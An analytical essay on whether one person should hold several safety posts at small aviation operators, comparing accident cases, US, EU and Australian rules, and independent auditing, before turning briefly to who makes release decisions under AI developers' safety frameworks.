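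*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), a study of product recalls by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, is more favorable to founders. Companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options had more recalls, but the link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder, possibly because founders care more about the company's reputation than hired managers do. However, the study is mainly about pay and doesn't show that founders have fewer recalls overall.

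*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, suggests why the averages may show so little. The authors counted chief executives as powerful if, for example, they had founded the company or held all its top titles. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns and were among both the best and the worst performers. When nobody moderates a chief executive's decisions, the company's performance may depend more on how good that person is.

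These studies don't test whether safety follows the same pattern. If it does, the safest and the most dangerous small operators would both tend to have a single dominant head. An average could hide this. A passenger who can't tell a good owner from a bad one would still have reason to want a check on both.

None of this research proves causation, because boards don't hand out power at random. A company in trouble, for example, may give its chief executive more of it. Separating the roles of chair and chief executive at a company with 50,000 employees is also very different from hiring a second manager at a company with six.

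### Two companies run by one man

SkyWay Enterprises flew cargo around the Caribbean for FedEx. On 29 October 2014 one of its aeroplanes took off from Sint Maarten in darkness and rain, climbed to about 430 feet and crashed into the sea, killing both pilots. The Sint Maarten Civil Aviation Authority's *SkyWay Enterprises Inc., Flight 7101, Shorts SD3-60, N380MQ* (2016) attributes the crash to an illusion. A pilot who can't see the horizon may mistake the aeroplane's acceleration for its nose rising, and push the nose down.

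SkyWay's president was also its director of operations and had given the first officer the test that qualified him as a copilot. The chief pilot reported to the president. Both men told investigators that nobody had raised specific safety concerns with them and that they had seen no need for safety meetings. The company had no voluntary reporting system either.

A reporting system might have caught one warning. Two days before the crash, the same pilots ran the same aeroplane off the runway at the same airport. The captain reported that the steering, brakes and reverse thrust had failed, and an engineer serviced the hydraulics. Three months after the crash, the president told investigators he had since heard from the captain's colleagues that the captain had accidentally cut off the fuel to the engines during the excursion. If management had known at the time, it could have grounded him for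 a talk or more training.

Aerossurance's *Investigators Criticise Cargo Carrier's Culture & FAA Regulation After Fatal Somatogravic LOC-I* quotes the investigators' view that SkyWay showed "minimum compliance with regulations and resistance to change". When the company converted the aeroplane to carry cargo, it removed the autopilot, the collision and terrain warnings and both flight recorders, which the rules allowed. Without recorders, investigators could not establish which pilot was flying or whether the other tried to intervene.

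The SkyWay crash is weak evidence against combining posts. The investigators criticised the company's safety culture, but the contributing factors they listed were the darkness, the weather and the unfamiliar runway. They also found that the pilots had not worked together well enough to avoid the crash. A president with a separate director of operations could also have made the same savings on equipment.

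Alpine Adventures offers stronger but complicated evidence. The company flew tourists over the glaciers of New Zealand's South Island. On 21 November 2015 one of its helicopters crashed onto Fox Glacier in changeable weather, killing the pilot and six passengers. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) examined the company's management as well as the flight. According to its *Final Report AO-2015-007* (2019), the owner was also chief executive, operations manager and holder of the air operator certificate, and the company had no board. It had 13 helicopters, 13 full-time and part-time pilots and five bases.

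In March 2011, auditors from New Zealand's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), discussed with the owner whether someone else should become operations manager, because the business had grown. He said he would review the post before the company's certificate came up for renewal in 2012. The CAA renewed the certificate with the same people in the same posts. Before the Fox Glacier accident, two other company helicopters crashed in the mountains, one in 2012 and one in June 2015. Each time, the pilot had fewer than 900 flying hours.

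The most obvious failure, however, was in a post the owner did not hold. The official training manager had a full-time job at another company and had last trained anyone for Alpine in January 2012. A less senior pilot, the training supervisor, did the work without the CAA's approval. The pilot who crashed had spent little more than one summer flying in the mountains, and TAIC found that the company had not trained him properly or given him the experience its own grading scheme expected of a senior pilot.

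Aerossurance's *Regulator Missed the Chance to Intervene Before Fatal Tour Accident say TAIC* reports that TAIC found serious and persistent problems in senior management's oversight of the company. The owner almost certainly knew that the training manager was never there, since in January 2015 he asked the CAA to let him or the training supervisor take over the post. The CAA refused, and the absent manager kept the title. A separate operations manager might therefore have noticed only what the owner already knew. Some of the risk probably came from the kind of flying, since Aerossurance notes that a similar New Zealand company had a series of snow crashes in the same period.

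### The case for a single head

Alpine's training post gives some support for putting one person in charge. If the owner had taken it over, everyone would at least have known who was responsible for training. A second name on an organisation chart can be worse than none if it makes a regulator think that someone is doing the work.

A single person in charge can also act quickly. An owner who hears about a cracked part can ground the fleet without calling a meeting, and knows that they alone will be blamed if it flies. In a larger company, each manager may reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

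Something like this happened after a helicopter crash near Palmer, Alaska, on 27 March 2021. A Soloy Helicopters aircraft carrying skiers for Tordrillo Mountain Lodge hit a snow-covered ridge, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to the NTSB, Soloy did not know the helicopter was missing until nearly two hours after the crash, and the one survivor waited almost six hours in the cold and suffered severe frostbite.

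Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator, describes the confusion in Aviation Week's *Identifying Cause In A Fatal Heli-Skiing Crash, Part 3*. Soloy's director of operations thought he had delegated flight tracking to the lodge, although the FAA had not authorised this. The lodge's owner was unsure what had happened and hesitated to act. The guide who first became worried worked for neither company, but the local ski businesses had informally agreed to watch one another's flights. Several people had part of the information, but none was clearly responsible for calling for rescue.

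The same confusion can arise inside a large company. In August 2011 an air ambulance helicopter crashed near Mosby, Missouri, after running out of fuel, killing four people. Its operator was the one with 404 helicopters. Before take-off the pilot told a communications specialist that he didn't have enough fuel to reach the hospital. The specialist was not qualified to advise him, and neither of them called the company's operations centre, where experienced pilots were on duty. Even those pilots could not have overruled his decision to fly.

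These two accidents are good arguments for naming one person to make each urgent decision, but much weaker arguments for letting that person check their own work. Soloy could have made its director of operations solely responsible for starting a search and still had someone independent test its pilots. It needed better testing, since the NTSB listed poor training and pilot checks among the contributing causes of the crash. Making one person clearly answerable is not enough to prevent accidents either. Alpine's owner was answerable for his whole company, but seven people had died by the time a court fined him NZ$64,000.

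The Soloy case also suggests that separate posts may not solve the problem. Aviation Week reports that the company had a safety manager, a voluntary safety management system and a history of outside audits, but none of these had revealed the faults in its training or flight tracking. The FAA inspector who oversaw Soloy had once been its chief pilot and called it "one of my best operators". Such checks can miss faults when the people doing them trust the company too much or look in the wrong places.

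### A study that would settle the matter

A useful study would begin with a list of every operator in a country, including those that have never had an accident. For each month, it would record who held each post, who owned the operator, how many hours it flew, and where and in what kind of aircraft. Researchers could then compare operators of similar size doing similar work, with and without combined posts. They should look at the spread of results as well as the average, in case having one person in charge produces both the best and the worst operators.

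Accidents are rare, so the study would take years. If the two groups flew equal hours and one had a 50% higher accident rate, researchers would need about 200 accidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. American Part 135 flights had about 44 accidents a year in the NTSB's sample, so this would take four or five years. If the companies with combined posts did only a tenth of the flying, it would take nearly nine years. A study of fatal accidents alone would take about 22 years if the groups flew equal hours, and about 44 if the companies with combined posts did a tenth of the flying.

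Flight data would give an answer much sooner, because overly fast landings, flights below the minimum height and overlong pilot shifts are far more common than crashes. Researchers can count them from automatic records without relying on the manager. Voluntary hazard reports would be a poor measure, because a company that improves its checks will probably receive more of them.

Careful owners may be more willing to share authority, so a difference between companies could still come from the owner rather than from separating the posts. To rule this out, a regulator would have to decide by lottery which companies changed first. For example, it could require every operator with between five and 20 pilots to separate the director of operations from the chief pilot within four years, and draw lots for the year each had to comply. Companies still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Smaller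 companies may not have a second manager, so the regulator could pay for an outside reviewer and assign the starting dates in the same way. If recorded errors fell after each group changed, and not before, that would be strong evidence that the change caused the drop.

In the United States, some of the information already exists. The FAA knows who holds each required post, and since June 2024 the NTSB has been able to search its accident database by type of operator. The largest gap is the number of hours each company flies. The NTSB first recommended in 1972 that operators be required to report those hours.

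## Aviation rules on who may hold which posts

Regulators have had to set limits on combining posts without a study of that kind, and their limits differ. The FAA requires certain posts but can let a company do without some of them. In the European Union (EU), one person may hold several or even all of the required posts if that person is competent and has enough time. Australia also allows most combinations but generally bars the chief executive from being the safety manager.

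All three systems require operators to have certain named posts, whose holders the regulator must accept or at least know about.

### The United States

Part 135 requires a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance. The eCFR text does not state whether one person may hold two of these posts, but the FAA may approve fewer or different posts if the company shows that it can still operate "with the highest degree of safety". The company must base its case on the kind of flying it does, the number and type of its aircraft, and the area it covers, not on saving a salary. A company flying two aircraft by day around one island would have a better case than one flying two at night across several states.

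The exemption for single-pilot companies depends on the number of pilots, not the number of staff. A company with one pilot, three mechanics and a booking clerk does not have to fill any of the three posts, but a married couple who both fly for their own company must fill them unless the FAA approves a different arrangement.

The FAA writes the approved posts into the company's operations specifications, the detailed conditions attached to its certificate. Under the FAA's *N 8900.496*, a notice to inspectors, the director of operations and the chief pilot must be direct employees, so a small company can't fill either post with a consultant. The director of maintenance need not be a direct employee.

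The required qualifications make it easy for one pilot to serve as both chief pilot and director of operations. Under the eCFR's *Management personnel* rules, a first-time chief pilot needs three years as captain on charter or airline flights within the past six years. The pilot must also hold the right grade of pilot certificate and be qualified to captain at least one of the company's aircraft. The same three years would meet the experience requirement for a first-time director of operations, as would three years as a manager with operational control.

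The director of maintenance must be a certificated mechanic, qualified on both airframes and engines, with three years of recent experience. Most pilots do not have that certificate, so this requirement probably does more to prevent one person from running both flying and maintenance than any rule about combining posts. The FAA can waive the experience requirements for someone with comparable experience, and can withdraw the waiver at any time.

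### The European Union

The EU's air operations regulation requires an accountable manager and nominated persons for four areas: flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness (keeping the aircraft fit to fly). EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, publishes guidance on how to comply, and national authorities judge each company. The guidance includes the tests for whether one person may hold more than one post, in wording that dates from 2014.

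One test is competence, so someone who holds three posts must meet the same requirements for each as someone who holds only that post. The head of flight operations, for example, should have five years of relevant work experience, at least two of them in aviation, and should hold or have held a pilot's licence. The head of crew training, or a deputy, should be a current instructor on an aircraft the company flies.

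The other test is capacity, meaning enough time to do all the jobs properly. It depends mainly on the scale of the operation, although a complicated company may have to separate posts that a simple one of the same size could combine. Managers' contracts should give them enough hours for their duties. EASA does not set a maximum number of aircraft, pilots or posts per person. An hours budget like the one for the overloaded chief pilot would be a sensible way to demonstrate capacity, but EASA does not ask for one in its guidance on combined posts.

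A manager could pass both tests and still review only his own work. EASA deals with that problem separately, most clearly for the smallest companies. It accepts a "one-man organisation" in which the accountable manager fills every nominated post, as long as an independent person carries out the audits.

The safety manager is not one of the nominated persons, but according to EASA's *FAQ n.19148* (2014), no guidance prevented the safety manager of a complex operator from also holding a nominated post. The operator decides whether the combination is workable, and the national authority then assesses whether it suits the company's size, activities and risks. Australia is stricter on this point, even with very small companies.

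### Australia

Australia's present rules took effect in December 2021, 14 years after the Lockhart River coroner made a recommendation on limiting multiple roles held by one person. The Australian Government's *Civil Aviation Safety Amendment (Part 119) Regulations 2018* (2018) require every air transport operator to have a safety manager. Australian law calls the holders of named posts "key personnel", and the others are the chief executive, the head of flying operations and the head of training and checking. According to CASA's *(OPS.10) Key personnel assessment* (2025), an operator needs a separate head of maintenance only if another regulation requires one. Otherwise, the chief executive and the head of flying operations share responsibility for maintenance.

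The limits on combining these posts all concern the safety manager:

- The chief executive may also be safety manager only in unforeseen circumstances, and for no more than seven consecutive days unless CASA approves a longer period.
- The head of flying operations may also be safety manager if CASA approves. In unforeseen circumstances the same seven days apply without approval.
- The head of training and checking may also be safety manager, with no specific restriction.

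CASA's *Australian air transport operators* (2025) confirms that one person in a small company may be chief executive, head of flying operations and head of training and checking. It also explains the concern about a safety manager who is also head of flying operations, who would have to report on his or her own procedures if an investigation found them faulty. CASA suggests that an independent person could review such an investigation. CASA is more likely to approve this second combination at a small, simple company, where other staff are also least able to provide a second opinion.

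The safety manager should have direct access to the chief executive, but can work part-time, be a contractor or also fly for the company. These concessions matter because the post was new for small charter companies, as was the requirement for all of them to have a safety management system and a system for training and checking their crews. In its explanatory statement, the Australian Government (2018) justified the changes partly by citing an accident rate for small charter aeroplanes 11 times that of small aeroplanes on scheduled services. That gap is a good reason to look closely at charter flying, but it does not show how much of it a safety manager would remove.

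CASA also eased the transition. It temporarily relaxed the licence requirement for some heads of flying operations at companies that already held a certificate.

The new rules might still have allowed both of the Australian arrangements that preceded fatal accidents. The owner of Wyndham Aviation could still have been chief executive, chief pilot and head of training. He would have needed somebody else as safety manager, but he might have chosen his only other pilot, who shared his mistaken belief about the beach. At Transair, one man held the same three posts and the maintenance controller was safety manager. None of the specific limits forbids that combination today. CASA would have to object on the more general ground that the structure did not suit the company's size and complexity, which its inspectors failed to reassess as Transair grew.

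### When a post falls vacant

American companies must have qualified people in the posts and notify the FAA of a vacancy within ten days, but the rule sets no deadline for filling it and does not explicitly require them to stop flying in the meantime. European companies should arrange for supervision to continue when a nominated person is away, and should report unforeseen changes to the authority as early as possible.

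Australia is much stricter. A company must keep every key post filled as a condition of its certificate, and it may name alternates in advance. CASA assesses alternates, but they don't need all the qualifications of the person they replace. An alternate can serve for up to 35 days without further approval. If a key person is away and the company has no approved alternate, it must stop operating.

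A head of flying operations who has spent all day in the cockpit must then take a rest period, and can't be on duty as a manager during it. CASA says that if the company has organised the job so that the head must be present, it needs an alternate. Flights can continue during the rest period if other staff can assign aircraft and crews under a written process and the head regularly reviews their work.

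| | United States (Part 135) | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts required | Director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance; none if the company uses only one pilot | Accountable manager, plus nominated persons for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness | Chief executive, head of flying operations, head of training and checking, safety manager; sometimes a head of maintenance |
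| Combinations allowed | Fewer posts, with approval | Any that pass the tests of competence and capacity | Most; the chief executive can be safety manager only in unforeseen circumstances, and the head of flying operations usually needs approval |
| Who decides | FAA | The company proposes and the national authority assesses | The regulations set the limits; CASA grants approvals and assesses each person |
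| If a post falls vacant | Tell the FAA within ten days | Keep supervision going and report unforeseen changes early | Use an approved alternate or stop flying, apart from the short-term exceptions for the safety manager's post |

### One owner who wants three posts

A hypothetical company has two twin-engine aeroplanes and four staff: the owner, two other pilots and a mechanic. The owner has been a charter captain for ten years and is an instructor. She wants to be accountable manager, chief pilot and safety manager.

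In the United States she could probably hold all three posts. With three pilots, the company can't use the single-pilot exemption, so it also needs a director of operations. She could appoint the more senior of her pilots, if he has enough experience, or ask the FAA to let her hold that post too. The mechanic could be director of maintenance. Safety manager is not one of the three required management posts, and the safety management rule doesn't bar her, as accountable executive, from designating herself to run the system. But the rule is written on the assumption that the managers who run the system report to the accountable executive, so she would be reporting to herself.

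A European authority would consider whether a pilot who wants to be accountable manager, chief pilot and safety manager is qualified and has enough time. Suppose those posts take 10, 12 and 8 hours a week, and she also spends 25 hours on charter flights, for a total of 55. If she works 45 hours a week, the authority would have good reason to refuse. She would have a reasonable case if she gave 10 hours of flying to the other pilots. The company would still need nominated persons for training, ground operations and airworthiness. Any of those posts she took herself would add to her hours, and someone else would have to audit her work.

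In Australia, one person could be chief executive, head of flying operations and head of training and checking at a small operator, but a colleague or part-time contractor would have to be safety manager. CASA can let the head of flying operations double as safety manager, but not if that person is also the chief executive.

If a company holds the certificate, she might get round this by making the senior pilot chief executive and asking CASA to approve her for the other two posts. If she holds it in her own name, she must be chief executive herself. CASA would have to be satisfied that the senior pilot had enough experience of managing people, money and air operations. But as the owner, she could still dismiss the chief executive she was supposed to answer to.

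Suppose she accepts the rule, makes the senior pilot safety manager, and he resigns without notice. She can cover his post for seven days, after which she needs an approved alternate or CASA's permission to continue. CASA recommends that she explain how she will recruit a replacement and do the safety work in the meantime, and describe the company's recent safety record. That record comes from the safety management system, which she is now running. If the company were American, his departure would leave one of the three required posts vacant only if he was also director of operations.

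### The cost of strict and flexible rules

A strict rule is hardest on companies with no spare staff. Under Australia's rule, each of the 275 American companies with only one employee would have to find a second person or close. Using a contractor as the second person would be cheaper. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 a day, one day a month would cost $12,000 a year, or $40 a flight for a company that makes 300 flights a year. Many owners could afford that, but the contractor would work with the company only 12 days a year.

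Strict separation can therefore produce a safety manager who has the title but little time or power, much like Alpine Adventures' absent training manager or Broome Aviation's part-time stand-in. In the invented company, the senior pilot would depend on the owner for his pay, his flying and probably his next reference. He could easily talk to her, since she is also the chief executive and works in the same room, but he would most need to question her decisions. The rule usefully guarantees that someone other than the owner sees the hazard reports, though it gives that person no way to make her act.

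Flexible rules avoid closing safe companies, but the result depends heavily on the inspector, who may have little guidance. CAA North Macedonia's *Nominated persons qualification review Checklist* (2026), which follows EASA's rules, has an entry on combined posts that repeats EASA's wording, that the arrangement should be "suitable and properly matched" to the operation, and gives boxes to mark. It sets no threshold for pilots, aircraft or hours, so two careful inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Sofema Aviation Services' *Addressing Nominated Post Holder Competence within EASA Domains* (2025) claims that national authorities vary significantly in how they apply EASA's competence requirements. Sofema has an interest in the matter because it sells training to people who want these posts, but such general wording would be expected to produce that variation.

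A second opinion inside the regulator could reduce dependence on one inspector. In May 2025, CASA began requiring a separate person to endorse every recommendation on key personnel. However, the endorser's listed duties are to check that the forms are complete and in the right place. This might catch an inspector who has skipped part of an assessment, as happened at Broome, but probably not one who has misjudged how much work a manager can do. An inspector with the necessary delegated power can also issue the approval for a person they assessed.

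Regulators could keep the flexible approach and make it less fragile by writing limits into each approval. After seeing an hours budget, an inspector might allow one person to be both accountable manager and chief pilot for up to four pilots, two aircraft and one base. The approval would lapse if the company exceeded any of these limits. Inspectors would still have to choose the limits, and some would choose badly. But a company growing in small steps, as Transair did, would eventually have to reapply, and an inspector could not answer that application with "nil change".

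## Independent review in an operator with few staff

When one person can hold several posts, it matters a great deal whether someone else checks that person's work. EASA requires its one-man organisations to have an independent auditor. Planned audits of this kind, called compliance monitoring (formerly the quality system), check whether an operator follows the rules and its own procedures.

### From audit plan to closed finding

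For small operators, EASA provides a sample checklist and a one-page form for reporting faults. An invented audit of how a charter company weighs its passengers shows how the process works:

1. The yearly plan gives each subject a date and an auditor. Loading is due in March, and the checklist calls for at least five load sheets.
2. The auditor gathers evidence. She picks five sheets, compares them with the manual and asks staff to show her how they weigh a passenger. Two sheets give every passenger the same weight.
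3. She writes a finding, which states the requirement, the evidence and how serious the fault is.
4. The manager in charge of loading looks for the root cause. Both flights left from an airstrip where the company has no scales.
5. He corrects the two faulty sheets, then takes corrective action to stop the fault recurring, which here means buying scales by an agreed date.
6. The auditor follows up in June. She goes to the airstrip, watches staff use the scales, checks five new sheets and closes the finding.
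7. The accountable manager receives a report of the findings and of any corrections that are late.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the manager had attributed the fault to forgetfulness, he would have sent a reminder and left the airstrip without scales.

Five sheets are also a small sample. If one sheet in ten is wrong, five sheets picked at random have only a 41% chance of including a faulty one. With 20 sheets the chance is 88%.

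### What makes an auditor independent

Under EASA's guidance, auditors must not be responsible for the function, procedure or product they audit. The compliance monitoring manager, who runs the programme, should have direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the company. The EU rule reproduced in Sofema's *What Does EASA Expect within a Compliance Monitoring* (2024) requires companies that manage aircraft maintenance to report findings to the accountable manager.

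Someone who holds two roles also needs enough time for both. EASA lets one person be both compliance monitoring manager and safety manager, but expects the accountable manager to provide enough resources for both jobs. North Macedonia CAA's *Compliance Monitoring System audit checklist* (2026) includes inspector checks of the number of compliance staff, their reporting lines and how the company keeps its auditors independent.

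Finally, auditors need protection from losing their job or contract because of what they find. EASA's guidance on compliance monitoring doesn't provide any.

The compliance monitoring manager should not normally hold any of the nominated posts, such as head of flight operations. At a "non-complex" operator, though, an accountable manager with the right knowledge and experience may do the job. An operator with more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff counts as complex. A smaller one may also count as complex if, for example, it flies several types of aircraft, works in mountains or contracts out much of its activity. According to EASA's *How can an NCC operator establish if its organisation is complex*, which deals with non-commercial operators, the operator decides for itself whether it is complex, and the authority may challenge the decision. According to the same page, an accountable manager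 who runs compliance monitoring must still keep the audits independent.

An operator of any size may use outside auditors. The compliance monitoring manager is responsible for their work, and the operator must make sure they understand both auditing and the kind of flying involved. The operator remains responsible for fixing any problems the auditors find.

This arrangement has a weak point when the owner is also the compliance monitoring manager, because the decisions that follow the outside audit are then not independent. On EASA's form, that manager decides whether a finding needs corrective action, and later confirms that the action has worked. If an outside auditor criticises the owner's flying, the owner can tick "Corrective action not required", or order a correction, carry it out and approve it.

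### Maintenance work that a second person must inspect

The rules require work such as connecting a control cable to be inspected before the aircraft flies. If a mechanic connected the cable backwards, an audit three months later would be too late.

American Part 135 operators must list the maintenance jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and nobody may carry out the required inspection of their own work. Only a manager in overall charge of both inspection and maintenance may overrule the inspector. In a small company that is probably the director of maintenance, who may be under pressure to return the aircraft to service. These requirements generally apply to aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, so they don't cover many of the aircraft flown by the smallest operators.

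European maintenance companies must use a method of catching errors after a critical task, usually an inspection by a second qualified person. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available, EASA's guidance lets that person reinspect their own work. Because this is self-review, the errors it catches will mostly be slips such as a loose bolt.

### The American rule and the pilot who works alone

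The FAA first proposed to give Part 135 operators two years to comply with its 2024 rule on safety management systems, but extended this to three after they objected. The FAA's FAQ lists the deadline as 28 May 2027, and Business Jet Traveler was still reporting a 2027 deadline in August 2026.

Existing operators must send the FAA a declaration that they comply. The FAA checks the system during routine inspections rather than approving it beforehand. New applicants need a working system before they can get a certificate, according to FAA (2025) instructions to inspectors.

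FAA's *14 CFR 5.9* lists 13 provisions that don't apply to a pilot who does everything alone:

| Subject | Provisions that don't apply | What the pilot must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Employee reporting and disciplinary policies; documenting the policy and communicating it to staff: 5.21(a)(4), 5.21(a)(5), 5.21(c), 5.25(b)(3) | Set safety objectives, adopt a code of ethics and review the policy |
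| Responsibilities | Defining what managers and employees answer for; stating which managers may accept risks; appointing safety managers: 5.23(a)(2), 5.23(a)(3), 5.23(b), 5.25(c) | Take final responsibility for safety |
| Emergencies | Delegating authority and assigning duties to staff: 5.27(a), 5.27(b) | Coordinate any necessary plan with outside organisations |
| Communication | Confidential employee reports; internal safety messages; keeping records of communications: 5.71(a)(7), 5.93, 5.97(d) | Warn outside organisations about hazards they could deal with |
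| Managing risk | None | Identify hazards, assess and control the risks, check that the controls work, and keep records |

The relief is narrow because, to qualify, the pilot must personally do everything that directly supports safe flight, including refuelling, flight planning, loading calculations, coordinating maintenance and making financial decisions that affect safety. The FAA told air tour operators that a single pilot with several employees must meet all the requirements, and the wording for charter companies is the same. Roughly half of the one-captain operators have other employees, so they probably get no relief. A pilot whose only colleague refuels the aeroplane may therefore need a confidential reporting system, even though the pilot would know who had sent any report. FAA (2026) guidance to inspectors puts other one-person organisations, such as a lone mechanic, in the same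 category as the lone pilot.

The FAA dropped the reporting requirement for lone pilots because they would be sending reports to themselves. Some commenters wanted to exempt single-pilot companies entirely, and one argued that documenting decisions could distract a pilot from more important duties. The FAA replied that people who pay for a flight expect it to be safe no matter how many pilots the company employs.

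That is a reasonable principle, but the FAA had little evidence that the rule would help one-captain operators. It considered exempting all of them, which would have saved them about $3 million a year, or roughly $5,500 each. They make up 30% of Part 135 operators and would bear about 8% of the cost. They had only one of the 35 accidents that the FAA thought a safety management system might have mitigated, but one accident is too few to show that the benefit is small.

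Internal review in a one-person company is mostly self-review, though a written record may still help. A pilot who has written down the same sticking fuel gauge three times is more likely to get it fixed than one who relies on memory. An inspector can also examine the record. The FAA's 2025 instructions place lone pilots in a separate inspection group.

Other people check parts of a lone pilot's work. Part 135 pilots must pass regular flight tests with an FAA inspector or an approved check pilot, including a yearly check on a route. Unless the pilot is also a qualified mechanic, someone else has to do all but the simplest maintenance. But none of them is there when the pilot decides, on an ordinary day, whether the weather is good enough to fly. Two lone pilots could give each other a little more help by swapping records for a day each year and discussing which of the other's flights they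 would have refused.

### Six staff and one owner

A hypothetical European charter company has six staff. The owner is the accountable manager, heads flight operations and also flies. The senior pilot heads crew training and is the safety manager. The other four are a junior pilot, an airworthiness manager, a mechanic and an office manager who runs ground operations. The authority accepts that the company is non-complex, and the owner has the experience to run compliance monitoring.

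| Subject | Who runs it | Who audits it | Outside days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight operations, including one observed trip | Owner | Outside auditor | 2 |
| Management, hazard reports and the compliance programme | Owner and senior pilot | Outside auditor | 1 |
| Airworthiness | Airworthiness manager | Outside auditor | 1 |
| Crew training | Senior pilot | Owner, except for his own file | 0 |
| Loading and ground handling | Office manager | Owner, except for his own flights | 0 |

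The owner can't audit flight operations or management because he is responsible for them. He doesn't run airworthiness, but he can't audit that either because he isn't an engineer and wouldn't know what to look for. He may audit crew training and loading, although an inspector could fairly object that he saves money if the training is short. The outside auditor also reads the owner's training file and load sheets. Together with the report, this takes another day. A follow-up visit brings the total to six days.

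The company could pay a contractor for those six days or exchange auditors with a similar operator. Under an exchange, the other operator would send an experienced pilot with some knowledge of maintenance records, and the owner would send his senior pilot in return. These figures are invented too:

| | Contracted auditor | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Days of audit received | 6 | 6 |
| Days of audit given in return | 0 | 6 |
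| Fee, at €1,000 a day | €6,000 | €0 |
| Freelance pilot to cover for the senior pilot, at €600 a day | €0 | €3,600 |
| Travel | €800 | €800 |
| Training the senior pilot to audit, first year only | €0 | €1,200 |
| First-year total | €6,800 | €5,600 |
| Each later year | €6,800 | €4,400 |

If the senior pilot visits in the quiet season, the company may not need a freelance pilot, and the exchange would then cost only €800 in later years.

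The contractor needs the owner's goodwill to be hired again. An auditor from the other operator doesn't, but may be lenient in the hope that the company will be lenient in return. The two operators may also compete for customers or share bad local habits. With three operators, A could audit B, B could audit C and C could audit A, so that no operator would audit its own auditor.

I would use the exchange for flight operations, because a working charter pilot is more likely to notice a rushed departure or an optimistic fuel plan. A contractor with an engineering background would be better for airworthiness. In either case, the outside auditor, not the owner, should decide when to close a finding about the owner's work.

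### Who pays the auditor

A contract auditor who reports ten serious findings may not get another contract. The owner doesn't have to threaten anything, because both know other auditors are available. A three-year contract would help, especially if the owner had to explain any early termination to the regulator. Sending each report to the regulator and the owner at the same time would also help.

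Contractors can also end up reviewing their own work. AVweb reports that smaller American operators preparing for the 2027 deadline often rely on outside consultants. A consultant who wrote a company's procedures should not also audit them.

A recent American case shows that a check by an outsider can be worthless. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* describes the FAA's decision to end exemptions that let pilots fly alone in certain older Cessna business jets certificated for two pilots. The FAA reviewed 14 exemption holders and withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13, because they had broken the conditions or hadn't answered its questions. It also found improper checks, including falsified records, by designated pilot examiners, who are private individuals the FAA authorises to test pilots, usually for a fee the pilot pays.

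One pilot had received an improper check six months before a crash near San Diego in May 2025 that killed all six people on board. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash. These exemptions were not part of the charter rules, and AVweb doesn't report why the examiners acted as they did, so the case doesn't show that fees were to blame.

### Audits that never see a flight

EASA's sample checklist for small operators mostly covers documents: flight plans, load sheets, licences, training files and duty records. It includes at least one check of how each aircraft is actually loaded, but it doesn't include watching a flight. EASA's list of typical audit subjects for complex operators does include "actual flight operations". Small operators are allowed to add an observed flight and should, because they have fewer staff who might notice a bad habit.

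An operator's records can look fine even when its flying is dangerous. At Agnes Water, an auditor could have read every load sheet without learning that the pilots had guessed the weights. Pilots may also fly more carefully with an auditor on board, so the auditor should also pick several ordinary days at random and compare the aircraft's recorded tracks with the manual.

Regulators visit too rarely to provide independent review themselves. CASA made two scheduled one-day inspections at Agnes Water in more than seven years. EU authorities must normally complete an inspection cycle every two years, but can extend the cycle for operators with a good record. If a company flies 250 days a year and an inspector spends one day there every two years, the inspector sees one flying day in 500.

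But the owner can't dismiss an inspector. During a short visit, an inspector could read the outside auditor's reports, choose two closed findings and ask to see the repairs. That would take an hour or two and make it harder for the owner to ignore the auditor.

### Do these systems prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety management systems (SMS) reduce accidents at small operators. When commenters raised this, the FAA acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS". It relied on expert judgement about past accidents and on reports from companies that had adopted a system voluntarily. One of these companies said its executives heard about new safety problems sooner, and another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. In Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026), a member of an industry safety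 committee says such a programme "changed the dynamic of the company". These accounts are encouraging, but companies with disappointing results have less reason to report them.

A firm called Aviation Safety Solutions told the FAA that operators at the highest stage of a voluntary business aviation standard had gone 20 years without a fatal accident. The FAA did not have the data to confirm this. Even if it is true, operators that reach the top of a voluntary standard were probably unusually careful to begin with.

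The voluntary programme was also too small to settle the question. In October 2023 it had 45 of the roughly 1,850 Part 135 operators. Part 135 operators had about 43 accidents a year between 2015 and 2019, so 45 average operators would have about one a year between them. Even if the system halved their accidents, showing the reduction reliably would take more than 20 years of records.

The FAA thought a safety management system might have prevented several accidents, including the 2020 helicopter crash at Calabasas, California, which killed nine people. But the operator in that crash already had a system, and the NTSB listed the company's failure to use and oversee it properly as a contributing factor.

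Several trade groups asked the FAA to introduce the new requirement in stages. The agency could then have randomly chosen the order in which companies had to comply, which could have produced better evidence. It set a single deadline instead, so researchers can only compare companies that chose to comply early with those that waited until 2027.

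## Who makes safety decisions in young AI firms

Aviation regulators specify which management posts a charter company must fill, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own. They describe these posts in frontier safety frameworks, which they write, apply and revise themselves. Some frameworks make clear who can release or stop a model, while others barely address this.

### From test results to release

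Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out the most detailed process for these decisions. The company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a risk report. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on the draft. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans for development or release that depend on it. They are required only afterwards to send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

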